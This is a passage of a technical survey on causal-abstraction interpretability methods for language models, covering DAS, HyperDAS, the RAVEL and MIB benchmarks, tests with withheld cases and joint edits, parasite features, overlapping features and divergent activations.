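Sun and colleagues discuss the shortcut only for HyperDAS. We can infer that a map acting only on the city's name cannot use it in a left-to-right model such as Llama, because activations at the name hold no information about a question that comes later.

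HyperDAS usually edits the entity's name, but it avoids this limit because its hypernetwork processes the rest of the prompt before selecting the edit. The table lists other cases.

| What the method edits | Information about the question |
|---|---|
| The entity's name, with the question after it | none, unless the method also reads later tokens |
| The entity's name, with some of the question before it, as in "People in Paris speak" | partial |
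| The entity's name, after solved examples of the same question | probably complete |
| The last token of the prompt | complete |
| Any token in a model such as BERT, which reads in both directions | possibly complete |

The method needs both access to the question and a way to act on it. When an expressive map edits the last token, its inverse receives the source's block along with the base's other coordinates, which can identify the question. A single invertible map could therefore implement the HyperDAS shortcut, with its inverse using the source's block when the question is about the target attribute and restoring the base's original activation otherwise.

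An orthogonal matrix cannot switch an edit off in this way, because the edit always adds P(h_source − h_base), with the same P for every question. Later layers may still respond differently depending on the question, but that difference comes from the network, not the map.

*MIB*'s baselines on the RAVEL data edit the representation at either the last token of the city's name or the last token of the prompt, and the benchmark keeps the better of the two positions for each layer. An expressive map could therefore get its best score at the last token of the prompt, where it has access to the question.

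The method would still need to get the right value from the source, which is harder at the end of the prompt. Half of the source prompts ask about a different attribute from the base prompt, and the rest are sentences from Wikipedia. If the base asks for a city's continent and the source asks for Tokyo's country, the source's last token may hold "Japan" and not "Asia". A linear map has no general way to turn a country into its continent, but an expressive map could learn which continent each country is in.

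### Non-linear training in the 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task tested submissions on MIB, and Arad and colleagues report large gains from two methods that add non-linear steps to DAS. Both came from the same team. These are the scores for Llama-3.1-8B at the best layer, with the random block that Muratore and Mathis tested on the same benchmark:

| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
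|---|---|---|---|
| Random block | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| DAS | 83 | 64 | 70 |
| DAS with a small network and tanh | 89 | 78 | 79 |
| DAS with tanh only | 89 | 79 | 79 |

For country, DAS closes 27% of the gap between the random block and a perfect score, while the tanh-only method closes 57%. Averaged over all layers, the tanh-only method leads DAS by 9 points for continent, 12 for country and 9 for language, so its gains are not due to a favorable choice of layer.

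MIB weights cause and isolation equally in a single score, so a 79 for country could come from 79 on both or from 58 on cause and 100 on isolation. One would expect the second result from a method that makes no edit on unrelated questions and often fails on related ones. The published scores don't distinguish these cases.

To judge whether the gains are real, we need to know what the non-linear steps do at test time. The first method passes the features x through

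x̂ = tanh(W_d · GeLU(W_u · x))

where W_u and W_d are learned matrices. GeLU is a smooth function that pushes negative numbers toward zero, and tanh squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. This allows training to combine features in ways that a rotation cannot. Arad and colleagues state that the method applies this step only during training. If so, the edit that MIB scores is an ordinary linear edit, and the small network has no chance to compute an answer during the test.

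The second method drops the matrices and keeps tanh. Arad and colleagues describe it as a simplified version of the first, so its non-linear step may also apply only in training. Even if tanh remained at test time, it would make no difference as long as the method also applied its inverse. Suppose a coordinate is z on the base and z′ on the source. The method would replace tanh(z) with tanh(z′) and then undo tanh, which gives the same result as overwriting z with z′.

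The two methods' similar scores also suggest that the gains are real. The method with the small network is much more expressive than the one with only tanh, but it scores no better on RAVEL. If the gains came from a map computing the answers itself, the more expressive method should have scored higher.

Results on two-digit addition, where the variable is whether the ones digits produce a carry, suggest the same conclusion. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. A map that could supply the variable by itself should do well here, since the carry is easy to compute from the digits. The method with only tanh scored 65 at its best layer and 53 on average, while DAS scored 65 and 54. The team did not submit the more expressive method for this task.

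A more ordinary explanation for the gains is that standard DAS training doesn't find the best linear block. MIB trained its DAS baseline on RAVEL for one pass over about 30,000 examples. SAEBench had already reached 87 on a similar test with a trained rotation and mask. The tanh step may just make training more stable by limiting the influence of very large activations.

Arad and colleagues are more cautious, pointing to the theorem that an unrestricted map can fit almost any algorithm. They call for more controls to check that a method finds variables in the model instead of learning them itself. Their concern would apply fully if a non-linear map remained in place during the test. But if the description of the training is accurate, the higher scores are better explained by improved linear blocks and are not evidence that the model stores these attributes non-linearly.

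### Putting the condition in the target instead of the edit

A method must be trained with information about which edits should have no effect. Programmable Semantic Interventions, Muratore and Mathis's method, is trained with this information but does not control when an edit is made.

Before training, the researcher writes down the possible answers and a rule for what each intervention should do to them. For RAVEL, the possible answers are all the continents, countries and languages in the data, each reduced to its first token. The method measures how the unedited model divides its probability among these answers. This division is called a reading. The rule for the target reading is

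target = γ · (source's reading) + (1 − γ) · (base's reading)

Here γ is 1 if the base prompt asks about the attribute being changed and 0 if it asks about another. Source prompts often do not mention the attribute, so the method gets the source's reading from a separate prompt that asks for it.

Suppose the edit is meant to replace Paris's continent with Tokyo's. For the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", γ is 1, and the target is the model's reading for Tokyo's continent. For "Paris is in the country of", γ is 0, and the target is the model's reading for Paris's country before any edit.

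The value of γ affects only the target. In both cases the method makes the same linear edit to the same block, and training has to find directions that can be edited without changing the second answer. In the HyperDAS shortcut, the equivalent of γ determines whether an edit happens at all. The two methods could reach the same isolate score, but only the fixed edit has to preserve the country while changing the activations.

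MDAS also makes one edit for all questions, but its target for an unrelated question is the correct answer with probability 1. If the unedited model gives "France" a probability of only 60%, an edit that raises this to 90% lowers the training error, even though the edit is supposed to have no effect on that answer. Under Muratore and Mathis's rule, such a change counts as an error if it alters how the model divides its probability among the listed answers.

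This precaution did not produce high scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 77 for continent, 63 for country and 67 for language at its best layer, but averaged over layers it was only 2 to 4 points above a random block. The precaution rules out one shortcut, but the method still depends on training to find a good block.

Muratore and Mathis also note that more than one block may follow the rule. A block that follows it could change the output by a route unrelated to the variable. Writing the rule in advance makes the test clearer, but it doesn't guarantee that only one block will pass.

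### Several algorithms that fit one network

More than one algorithm can fit the same network perfectly, even without a hypernetwork or an expressive map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

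The researchers took two candidate algorithms for this task and tried every way of assigning their variables to groups of neurons. After removing redundant assignments, they found 159 with a perfect IIA, including at least one for each algorithm. In a second network of the same size, they tested all 56 logical formulas for the task up to a fixed depth and found that four fit perfectly.

These four are more similar than their number suggests. The first computes "A or B" and "not both", then requires both results to be true. The second computes "both" and "neither", then requires both results to be false. These two use the same neurons and have the same structure, except that the second reverses the meaning of true and false for each variable.

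The other two formulas form a similar pair. They first compute whether exactly one input is true, then check again that at least one is. The four formulas therefore amount to two algorithms, one of which adds an unnecessary step.

The location was also not unique. In the second network, either of two first-layer neurons could serve as the variable "A or B" in the first formula. A researcher who tried only one of them would get a perfect score and might conclude that the network stored the variable only there.

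The study measured IIA for one variable at a time, so some of these explanations might fail joint interventions. Also, not every network fits several algorithms. In the six-object task, researchers trained networks to use one of two algorithms, and rotations clearly distinguished the two.

But ambiguity was common when the researchers repeated the search on other small networks, trained on various logical tasks. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect assignment. The median number rose from 8 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 3,700 in those with five. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, but going beyond four tasks brought no clear further reduction. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so we can't tell from these results how many explanations would fit them.

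## Testing on cases the map was not trained on

An expressive map can learn to pass the tests included in its training, so high isolate scores and joint IIA are much stronger evidence when the map was not trained on the isolation questions and joint edits used to measure them. If the network stores a variable in the block that the map found, its later layers normally use the value stored there, so they should use the new value in withheld cases too. A map that supplies the answers itself succeeds on a withheld case only if the rule it learned happens to cover that case.

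### What an experimenter can withhold

Most studies test on new pairs of base and source inputs. This withholds little, since both inputs may have appeared in other training pairs. An experimenter can also withhold whole kinds of case:

| Withheld | Example | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | cities that appear in no training pair | the map has learned each city separately |
| Prompt wordings | a new way to ask for the continent | the edit works only with familiar wordings |
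| Attributes used to test isolation | training checks the language, the test asks for the latitude | the map preserves only the answers that training checked |
| Combinations of variables | training edits continent or language, the test edits both | the edits interfere with each other |

RAVEL's Entity and Context settings cover the first two rows.

A new wording tests different things depending on whether it comes before or after the name. In a left-to-right model, a new question after the name leaves the edited activation unchanged, so it tests only how later layers respond to that activation. This is still useful with an expressive map, because the map may have produced an activation that is unlike any real city's and gives "Asia" only with the training templates. New words before the name also change the activations that the map receives.

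Withheld isolation attributes should be hard to infer from the ones used in training. If training already checks that Paris stays in France, the network will probably still say that its language is French, so asking about language adds little. Latitude is a better test, provided that the network answers correctly before the edit. Time zones are a poor choice when the edit targets the continent, because time zone names often include the continent, and the network could change its answer even after an edit that changes only the continent.

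### New names in the same task

Sutter and colleagues studied indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the correct name out of two. Their main experiments tested the map on new sentences, but the names had appeared in its training data. They therefore ran an additional experiment with separate sets of names for training and testing, intervening at layer 12 of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

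With new names, even complex maps gave no alignment on the untrained model, where the invertible network had previously reached an IIA of 100%. On the fully trained model, the invertible network still had a perfect IIA, and the orthogonal matrix had a reasonably high one.

The map failed to generalize to new names only for the untrained model, though the paper's discussion states the failure more broadly. The experiment is useful because the invertible network's IIA depended on the model when the names were new, which it had not with familiar names.

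Sutter and colleagues also note that their maps generalize to new samples from the training distribution, so these maps are not just lookup tables of training examples, as the one in their proof is. But the map for the untrained model fails on new names, which shows that the rule it learned depends on the particular names. This is probably because an untrained model gives each name an unrelated random representation, so the map has to learn how to handle each name individually. A trained model can represent the order of the names in a form common to all of them.

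The experiment has one variable, so it cannot test joint consistency, and it has no isolation questions. It also leaves out the two smallest trained models, which cannot do the task. If the invertible network's IIA on those two models stayed high with new names, the test would separate trained models from untrained ones but would not show whether a trained model can do the task.

### Separate data for fitting, choosing and testing

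An experimenter usually tries many layers and block sizes and keeps the best. If the same pairs both select the winner and provide its score, the score will be too high, because part of the winner's lead is luck. PLOT, the method that Chang and colleagues developed for locating variables, avoids this by using three separate sets of pairs:

1. On the fitting pairs, it swaps each variable in the causal model and each candidate group of activations in the network, and records how each swap changes the output. It then matches variables to groups with similar effects. The matching uses optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to pair up two collections of points.
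2. On the calibration pairs, it chooses how many groups to edit for each variable and how strongly.
3. On the test pairs, it measures IIA without changing anything further.

PLOT is much faster than a full search with DAS. On a multiple-choice task in Gemma-2-2B, searching all the layers with DAS took 510 minutes and reached an average IIA of 90%. Choosing the layers with PLOT first and training DAS only there took 25 minutes and reached 88%.

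A high IIA on new pairs does not show that a layer is the only place where the variable is stored. In one run on the multiple-choice task, DAS placed the answer symbol in layer 20, while PLOT's best version without DAS placed it in layer 24. Over five runs, their average IIAs for this variable were 87% and 96%, respectively. Both layers can be right, because a network carries information forward from layer to layer.

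PLOT can also move an activation only part of the way to the source's value, or past it. A high IIA then shows that the edit has the predicted effect on the output, but not that the edited activations hold the source's value. So Chang and colleagues describe the result as a recipe for an intervention rather than a translation of the network's states into the variable's values.

On hierarchical equality, PLOT scores about 99% on both sensitivity and invariance for each variable. Sensitivity covers pairs in which the source changes the variable, and invariance covers pairs in which it does not. Invariance checks that replacing "true" with another input's "true" has no effect, so a null intervention would score 100%. It does not test isolation, because it concerns only the variable being edited. Calibration also treats each variable separately, so two edits can use some of the same neurons.

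### Training on single edits and testing on joint ones

No published study appears to have trained an expressive map only on single interventions and then scored it on joint ones. Sutter and colleagues came closest, but their training data for the models with two variables included joint swaps.

*Learning Joint Interventional Effects from Single-Variable Interventions in Additive Models (2025)* addresses a related problem in causal inference, predicting the effect of a joint intervention from observational data and single interventions. It compares its predictions with those of an estimator trained on joint data. The method assumes that effects are additive. A good test of a map should include cases where they are not, since a map could otherwise pass by learning a separate change to the output for each edit and adding the changes together.

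In one possible test, a language model reads a record such as "Ana orders 2 red lamps at 5 euros each, with 3 euros for delivery on Monday", followed by a question. The three variables are the quantity, the unit price and the delivery charge, and the total is quantity × price + delivery. Suppose three source records supply a quantity of 4, a price of 7 and a delivery charge of 6.

| Edited variables | Predicted total | Total if the single effects were added |
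|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 13 |
| Quantity | 23 | 23 |
| Price | 17 | 17 |
| Delivery | 16 | 16 |
| Quantity and price | 31 | 27 |
| Quantity and delivery | 26 | 26 |
| Price and delivery | 20 | 20 |
| All three | 34 | 30 |

All eight predicted totals are different. Adding the effects of the individual changes gives the wrong total only when quantity and price change together, because the causal model multiplies quantity by price. An experimenter who tested only the other two pairs would miss this error.

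The full protocol has seven steps:

1. Keep only records for which the network answers every question correctly without an edit. Divide the customers, products and wordings into training, calibration and test groups.
2. Learn all three blocks in one invertible map, so that the order of the edits makes no difference. Use a left-to-right model and edit only the activations for the record, so that the map has no access to the question.
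3. Train only on single edits, with equal numbers for each variable. Include isolation questions about the color, but none about the customer or the delivery day.
4. Choose the layer, the block sizes and the map's settings using single edits on the calibration records. Choosing them by their joint IIA would turn the joint test into part of the training.
5. On the test records, measure the IIA for each single edit, each of the three pairs and the triple. After every edit, also ask about the customer and the delivery day.
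6. Repeat everything with an orthogonal matrix in place of the expressive map.
7. Repeat everything on a randomly initialized copy of the network, using the same records and the same two kinds of map.

Joint IIA should be somewhat lower than single IIA even if the edits do not interfere with each other. If each edit succeeds 95% of the time and the failures are independent, a pair should succeed about 90% of the time and the triple about 86%. The relevant gap is between this expected score and the measured one. With 1,000 tests, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about 2 points, so a score of 84% for the triple is no cause for concern, but 60% is.

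The gap means different things for linear and expressive maps. With a linear map, the activation after a joint edit is the base activation plus the changes made by the single edits. Training on single edits therefore fully determines the joint edit, and any extra failures come from how later layers respond. An expressive map can turn the same combination of blocks into almost any activation, so the map itself can cause a gap.

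### Reading the results

The table covers the main patterns for an expressive map. A score is "high" if it is well above the null intervention's score on the same tests or, for joint edits, close to the score expected from the single edits.

| Trained network | Random network | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Single, joint and withheld isolation scores all high | Single high, joint low | The map can supply single answers without the network's help, but the joint success depends on something in the trained network. This is the best result for the hypothesis. |
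| All high | All high | The map has learned a rule that covers the withheld cases. The scores are not evidence about the trained network. |
| All high | All low | The map needs something from the trained network, but perhaps only later layers that can produce numbers. |
| Single high, joint low | Single high, joint low | The map has probably fitted each edit separately, and training has made no visible difference. |
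| Single and joint high, withheld isolation low | Any | The edits change the total correctly but also change other facts about the order. |

Comparing the gaps on the two networks is useful only if the single scores are high on both. If the map never learns the single edits on the random network, its joint score there can't be much lower than its single score. The small gap would look like joint consistency even though the map had failed on both kinds of edit.

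If the orthogonal matrix fails the single edits and the expressive map passes everything, the network may store the variables non-linearly, or the map may be computing them itself. The first explanation is more likely if the map does much worse on the random network than on the trained one, but this does not prove it, because a trained network can make a variable easy to compute without using it. If the matrix passes the withheld tests and the expressive map does not, the expressive map has probably overfitted, and there is no reason to prefer it.

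### When a linear and an expressive map pass equally

If both maps pass every test with similar scores, the simplest conclusion is that the network stores the variables linearly, or nearly so, and that the extra capacity was unnecessary. The expressive map's score then adds little evidence. However, the two maps may still have found different blocks, even if their scores are equal.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* proves that two maps can differ by an invertible change of coordinates within a block, or by a reordering of the coordinates that keeps track of which block each belongs to, and still preserve every causal model built on those blocks. It also proves that any other difference breaks at least one such model, though not necessarily the one under test.

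A case adapted from one of its examples shows how a harmful difference between two maps can stay hidden. Suppose a concept is true when two binary coordinates, a and b, differ, and a third coordinate, c, belongs to another block. The first map leaves all three coordinates unchanged, while the second flips both a and b whenever c is 1. Flipping both never changes whether a and b differ, so edits with either map give the right answer about the concept. Now take a base where all three coordinates are 0 and a source where a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1. The first map's edit gives the network a = 1 and b = 0, but the second map's edit gives it a = 0 and b = 1. An isolation question whose answer depends on a alone would distinguish the two maps.

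An experimenter can also compare the blocks directly by fitting a function that predicts one map's block from the other's, then using it to transfer edits between the blocks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* did this for independently trained autoencoders in a small synthetic experiment, and the transferred edits had roughly the intended effects.

Even if the blocks match, both maps may have found a variable that the network does not use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, showed that linear maps can do this. Their method relies on two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs into two groups and one that changes the output. A linear map can read from the first and write to the second. For a block with one coordinate, the edit is

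h_new = h_base + (r · (h_source − h_base)) w

where r is the direction that the map reads and w is the direction that it writes. In an orthogonal matrix, r and w are the same. Other invertible linear maps require only that r · w = 1.

For example, suppose the first of two activations is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, and the network uses a plural verb when the second exceeds 1. The subject is a man in the base and a woman in the source. Both are singular, so the second activation is 0 in each. An orthogonal edit along one direction can raise it by at most 1, so the verb stays singular. With r = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), the edit raises it by 2 and the verb becomes plural. The intervention makes it look as though gender controls the number of the verb, which it does not in English.

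*Parasite Features* reports this result in Pythia-1b, using a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation. A test with withheld words did not expose the same problem in a task where Llama-3.1-8B classified the sentiment of sentences such as "The breakfast was impressive and rewarding". The map was trained to make entertainment nouns lead to "positive" and food nouns lead to "negative", whatever the adjectives. The test used none of the training nouns or adjectives. When the source noun came from the other category, the edit raised the probability of the target answer relative to the other answer by a factor of about 37.

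Testing on new entities does not rule out a false variable if the network separates them in the same way as the old ones. A random network may not expose the problem either, since it may lack suitable directions. A better control is to train the same kind of map on the same trained network with an obviously wrong causal model.

The addition task in *Parasite Features* includes such a control. In Llama-3.1-8B, the map could make a change in the carry from the ones digits shift the answer by 10, as correct addition requires. But it could also make the carry shift the answer by any number from 1 to 9, with an IIA of at least 96.6% for each, so the success with 10 is weak evidence that the model uses this representation of the carry. In the record example, an experimenter could run the same control by trying to make the day of delivery change the total by 7 euros.

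The same study also removed the two directions the map had found for the carry. Llama's accuracy on ordinary addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them. Removing two random directions left it at 99.1% on average. This doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the directions, since networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, but it is an easy check to run when both maps pass.

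### Finding the inputs on which an alignment holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that the edits fail at random on about a fifth of all pairs, or that they always work for some inputs and often fail for others. *Bucketing the Good Apples* introduces a method for telling these cases apart.

The method keeps only inputs that the network answers correctly and tests every pair in both directions. It then links two inputs in a graph if the swaps succeed both ways for every variable in the causal model. A search finds large groups, called buckets, in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. The remaining inputs go into a separate bucket. A classifier then learns to predict the bucket of an unseen input, which tests whether the division applies beyond the inputs in the graph.

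The clearest example is a version of GPT-2 small trained to compute "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. The researchers deliberately started with a causal model that had only one variable, the final answer. DAS found a block at an early position with an IIA of about 78%. The method divided the inputs into two buckets by whether "A and B" was true. When "A and B" is false, the answer is C, so a block that holds only C looks as though it holds the answer.

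The score fits this explanation, because a block that held exactly C would have a calculated IIA of 81%, compared with 53% for a null intervention. The researchers then added "A and B" to the causal model as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which separated A from B. This recovered the whole formula and ruled out an equivalent one, "(A or C) and (B or C)". They could not have told from the average of 78% alone which variable was missing.

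In a second task, Gemma-2-2B-Instruct read ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that the model finds the answer by the statement's position in the list. Overall, only 24% of the pairs were linked. One bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three statements and the last one, while the other held questions about the middle six. A classifier using sparse autoencoder features picked out a group of unseen inputs with an IIA of 98%. These swaps replaced the whole activation at one token, so they show where the hypothesis holds but do not test isolation.

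A high IIA within a bucket should still be compared with the IIA of a null intervention. For the language of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, MDAS reached an IIA of only 14.3% on withheld data, but about 98% within a bucket of mostly English-speaking cities and another of mostly Spanish-speaking ones. Most cities within each bucket share a language, so a null intervention would also score close to 100%. The buckets are informative because swaps between different languages mostly failed, but they do not show that the block holds the language even for English-speaking cities.

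The experiments in *Bucketing the Good Apples* mostly use causal models with one variable. The graph could also cover joint consistency if the experimenter linked inputs only when joint swaps succeed too. Large buckets would probably be harder to find under this rule, because errors accumulate when several variables interact.

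## What a failed check shows

An edit meant to change a city's country may also change its language, or two edits that each work alone may fail when made together. Either result could mean that the alignment map is bad. It could also mean that the network does not store the variables separately, that the test's expected answers are wrong, or that the edit has put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

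The wrong answers often help tell these cases apart. Suppose an experimenter replaces the country in the model's representation of Paris with Tokyo's, then asks which language people speak in Paris. The answer "Japanese" suggests the language moved along with the country. "Portuguese", or a word that isn't a language, suggests the edit damaged the activation. RAVEL's isolate score counts both as the same failure, so experimenters should record the answers as well as the score.

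### Attributes the network may not store separately

Huang and colleagues found that two pairs of city attributes in RAVEL were hard to separate, country and language, and latitude and longitude, while language and continent were separable. This held for all five of their supervised methods: the adversarial linear probe, DAS, the trained mask over neurons, and the versions of DAS and the mask that include isolation in training. These methods have different training errors, so a flaw in any one of them is an unlikely explanation. Llama2-7B probably stores the attributes in each hard-to-separate pair in overlapping ways.

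A city's language usually follows from its country, so an overlap between those two is easy to understand. Latitude and longitude are both numbers, and the network may represent them in nearly the same way. After an edit to the latitude, a wrong answer when the network is prompted for the longitude could show either of two problems. If the network gives the source city's longitude, the edit has changed both attributes together. If it gives the source city's latitude, it is failing to distinguish the two.

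A better method can rule out this explanation. Intervening on the continent block that DAS found often changed the time zone too, but MDAS removed most of this effect. The network can therefore keep the time zone while the continent changes, so the failure came from how DAS chose its block.

A failure by every method is weaker evidence, because all five methods select neurons or straight directions at a single token. Huang and colleagues point out that the network could spread an attribute over several tokens or layers. They also tested only one model. A more expressive map might separate country from language, but it would need the controls on withheld cases and random networks.

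The result also depends on the layer. MDAS isolated the country much better at layer 16, where its disentangle score peaked, than at layer 8, so a failure at an early layer does not show that the attributes are inseparable at later ones.

This trend has at least two possible explanations. The layers in between may move the attributes into separate directions. Or the network may compute the language and continent from the country in those layers, so that by layer 16 changing the country no longer affects them. In the second case, blocks for language and continent should start to work at about the layer where the isolate score for country rises.

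### When the other answer should change

A city's country determines its continent. If an edit changes Paris's country to Japan, a consistent network should output "Asia" as its continent, but RAVEL counts only "Europe" as correct. The check then fails because the expected answer is wrong, not because of a fault in the block.

Dependence between attributes can noticeably affect the scores. The isolate score for country averages over five other attributes. If the two cities are always on different continents and the network always updates the continent, the isolate score can't exceed 80, and the disentangle score can't exceed 90. Other attributes also depend on the country. No city in Japan has the longitude of Paris, so a perfect isolate score would require the network to represent a city that can't exist.

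MDAS reached an isolate score of 82.7 for country, which suggests that Llama2-7B can represent many such combinations. This is good evidence of separate storage, because a network that worked out every other attribute from the country could not produce them. A low score is less informative, since it could come from consistency or poor isolation. Huang and colleagues mention two benchmarks for editing facts in language models, MQuAKE and RippleEdits, that do account for such dependencies.

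An experimenter can distinguish consistency from shared storage by editing in both directions. The table shows the expected answers when Paris is the base and Tokyo is the source, assuming each edit happens in a layer where the network has the edited attribute but has not yet used it.

| How the network handles the two attributes | Continent after a country edit | Country after a continent edit |
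|---|---|---|
| Stores them independently | Europe | France |
| Stores them together | Asia | Japan |
| Works out the continent from the country | Asia | France |

If the results match the last row, the experimenter should add a link from country to continent in the causal model. The "Asia" in that row then counts as a success.

### Features that overlap

A network can also represent two concepts separately but along directions that are not at right angles, so changing one partly changes the other. *Superposition Without Interference?* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) proves an upper limit on the resulting errors.

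The theorem concerns a layer with d features, each with its own direction of length 1. The activations are the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The network reads a feature's strength by projecting the activations onto that feature's direction. If two directions are 60 degrees apart, their overlap (the cosine of the angle) is 0.5, so raising the strength of one feature by 2 raises the reading of the other by 1.

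The theorem compares the output after such an edit with the output if only the chosen feature had changed. The mismatch is the expected squared difference between the two sets of output probabilities, averaged over the choice of feature:

average mismatch ≤ ½ · a² · E‖(G − I)z‖² + ½ · a² · δ² · (d − 1) · μ

Here z is the list of feature strengths, G is the matrix of overlaps between features, and I is what G would be if no two features overlapped. The edit has size δ, a is the most the output step can amplify a change in the readings, and μ is the average squared overlap between two different features. The first term is present even without an edit, and the second grows with the square of δ.

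Small overlaps add up when there are many features. If a feature has an overlap of 0.1 (an angle of about 84 degrees) with each of 1,000 others, the squared overlaps sum to 10. An edit of size δ along that feature then changes the other readings by a combined length of about 3.2δ.

Training can reduce the overlaps but cannot remove them if a layer has more features than activations. Miller and colleagues cite the Welch bound, a lower limit on the average overlap, which implies that (d − 1) · μ is at least d/m − 1 for a layer with m activations. Their main experiment has 65,536 features and 2,304 activations, so (d − 1) · μ is at least 27. Edits could still succeed, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the mismatch. In a small example with 12 features in 8 dimensions, reducing the overlap did reduce the mismatch, but the theorem's limit was loose.

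The main experiment used Gemma 2 2B. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned a sparse autoencoder with a penalty on overlapping features and inserted it after layer 13. They then fine-tuned the language model on math problems with the autoencoder in place. To test interventions, they found features for 12 male first names and swapped one name's feature for another's while the model solved 30 problems, 3,960 tests in total.

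The new name appeared in 62.2% of the solutions without the penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The share of correct answers to the math problems did not differ significantly. In Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased.

These results are stronger evidence that the edits had their intended effect than that they had fewer side effects. Checking whether the new name appears is similar to computing a cause score, and a person's name has no bearing on the answer to a math problem. How much of the original solution's text survives the edit is a more direct measure of side effects. It rose only from 76.3% to 77.3% with the strictest penalty and fell to about 74% with the two milder ones. The experiment also changed the network, so it does not show how many failures in ordinary networks come from overlapping features.

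An orthogonal matrix can fail an isolation test when the network has two distinct features whose directions overlap. The matrix's blocks are always at right angles, so they can't match two features that are 60 degrees apart. An invertible linear map that can also stretch the space could give each feature its own coordinate. If such a map passes on withheld cases where the orthogonal matrix fails, overlap is a plausible cause. But the extra freedom can also create false variables, as in *Parasite Features*, so this comparison also needs the control with an obviously wrong causal model.

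### Activations that no input produces

Even if both values come from real inputs, their combination may be one that no real input produces. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) calls an activation divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce.

In a simple case with two activations, all natural inputs produce points within distance 1 of (0, 0). If the source is (1, 0) and the base is (0, 1), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1). This point is 1.41 from the center, so no natural input produces it. Grant and colleagues prove that coordinate swaps are guaranteed to stay within the natural range only if every combination of naturally occurring coordinate values is natural. If the range is also convex (without gaps or dents), it must be a box with sides parallel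 to the coordinate axes.

They measured divergence with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. They compared edited activations with natural ones, using the distance between two natural sets as a baseline. The distance exceeded this baseline for three kinds of intervention in language models: adding the average difference between two conditions, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the trained swaps from the price task in Alpaca.

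Divergence can be harmless. If a change v is added to a representation h, and a later weight matrix W satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so the change does not affect the output of W. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless to claims about the overall computation. It could still matter for a claim about individual weights, whose contributions may change even if those changes cancel out.

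They call divergence "pernicious" when it activates pathways that natural inputs leave inactive. In their example, a small network gives answer A when the sum of three hidden units is above zero. Natural inputs for A activate only the first or second unit. Adding the average difference between A and B inputs to a B input changes its answer to A, but only by activating the third unit. The intervention looks successful even though no natural input activates that unit.

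The same edit can have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Suppose an extended version of the network has an extra activation that supplies context. This activation must normally reach 1 before the network gives a third answer, C, but with the edit, anything above 0.75 is enough. An isolation test would pass with this activation at 0.5 and fail with it at 0.9. The failure would come from the unnatural activation, not from two variables sharing directions.

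Joint edits may increase this risk because they combine values from more inputs. In a higher-dimensional version of the circle example, suppose the natural activations fill a ball of radius 1 and each input differs from the center only in the part it contributes. One edit combines two inputs and can reach a distance of √2 (about 1.41) from the center. Two edits with separate sources can reach 1.73, and three can reach 2. A drop in joint IIA could therefore come from greater divergence even if each block is correct.

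However, a joint edit can also make the result more natural. Giving Paris only Tokyo's country creates an impossible city, but taking the country, continent, language and time zone all from Tokyo makes these attributes consistent again. So if joint edits fail when their sources differ but work when they share one, divergence is one possible cause of the failure. Copying everything from the shared source would also make the edits appear to work, so the experimenter should check that unrelated attributes stay the same.

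Another approach is to compare an edit with a control, as *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did in Gemma 3. Its edits changed the length of the activations by at most about 10%, which was within their natural variation. The control edits, made at the next token, moved the activations about as far but had a very different effect on the model's stated confidence, so divergence in general could not explain the effect of the original edits. Comparing successful and failed joint edits in the same way would show whether the failed ones had moved the activations further from natural ones.

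To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training error of DAS. For each edit, they average real activations that already have the values the edited activation is supposed to have. If h* is this average and h_new is the edited activation, the extra term is

L = ½ · ‖h_new − h*‖² − ½ · cos(h_new, h*)

This term rewards edits that end up near h* in both distance and direction. In the Alpaca task, a small weight on the term reduced divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task with ten classes, a version of the term limited to the causal directions reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. Maps trained this way also did better on groups of classes left out of training.

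The method reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and it requires real activations with the right combination of values. These were rare in the data for the Alpaca task, so Grant and colleagues had to generate more. There would be no real activations for a city in both France and Asia, so the method cannot help with isolation tests that require impossible combinations.

### A wrong causal model with real variables

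A map can match the right variables and still fail because the causal model combines them incorrectly. In the price task, the causal model answers "yes" if both checks are true. Suppose a network instead answers "yes" whenever the two checks agree. This network is right about every real price because no price fails both checks.

The two rules differ only after an edit that makes both checks false, when the causal model predicts "no" and the network answers "yes". This mismatch lowers IIA, so the experimenter may conclude that the blocks are wrong, even though they hold exactly the two checks.

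To tell whether a check failed because the rule is wrong or because the edit damaged the activation, the experimenter can group the results by the values of the variables after the edit. If the rule is wrong, the failures will be concentrated in one combination of values and have the same wrong answer whichever inputs supplied those values. A damaged activation is more likely to give answers that vary from one pair of inputs to another. After changing the rule, the experimenter needs to test it on new inputs, because with enough rules to choose from, one will fit almost any table of results by chance.

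A missing variable can have a similar effect, as in the GPT-2 task where the causal model at first had only one variable.

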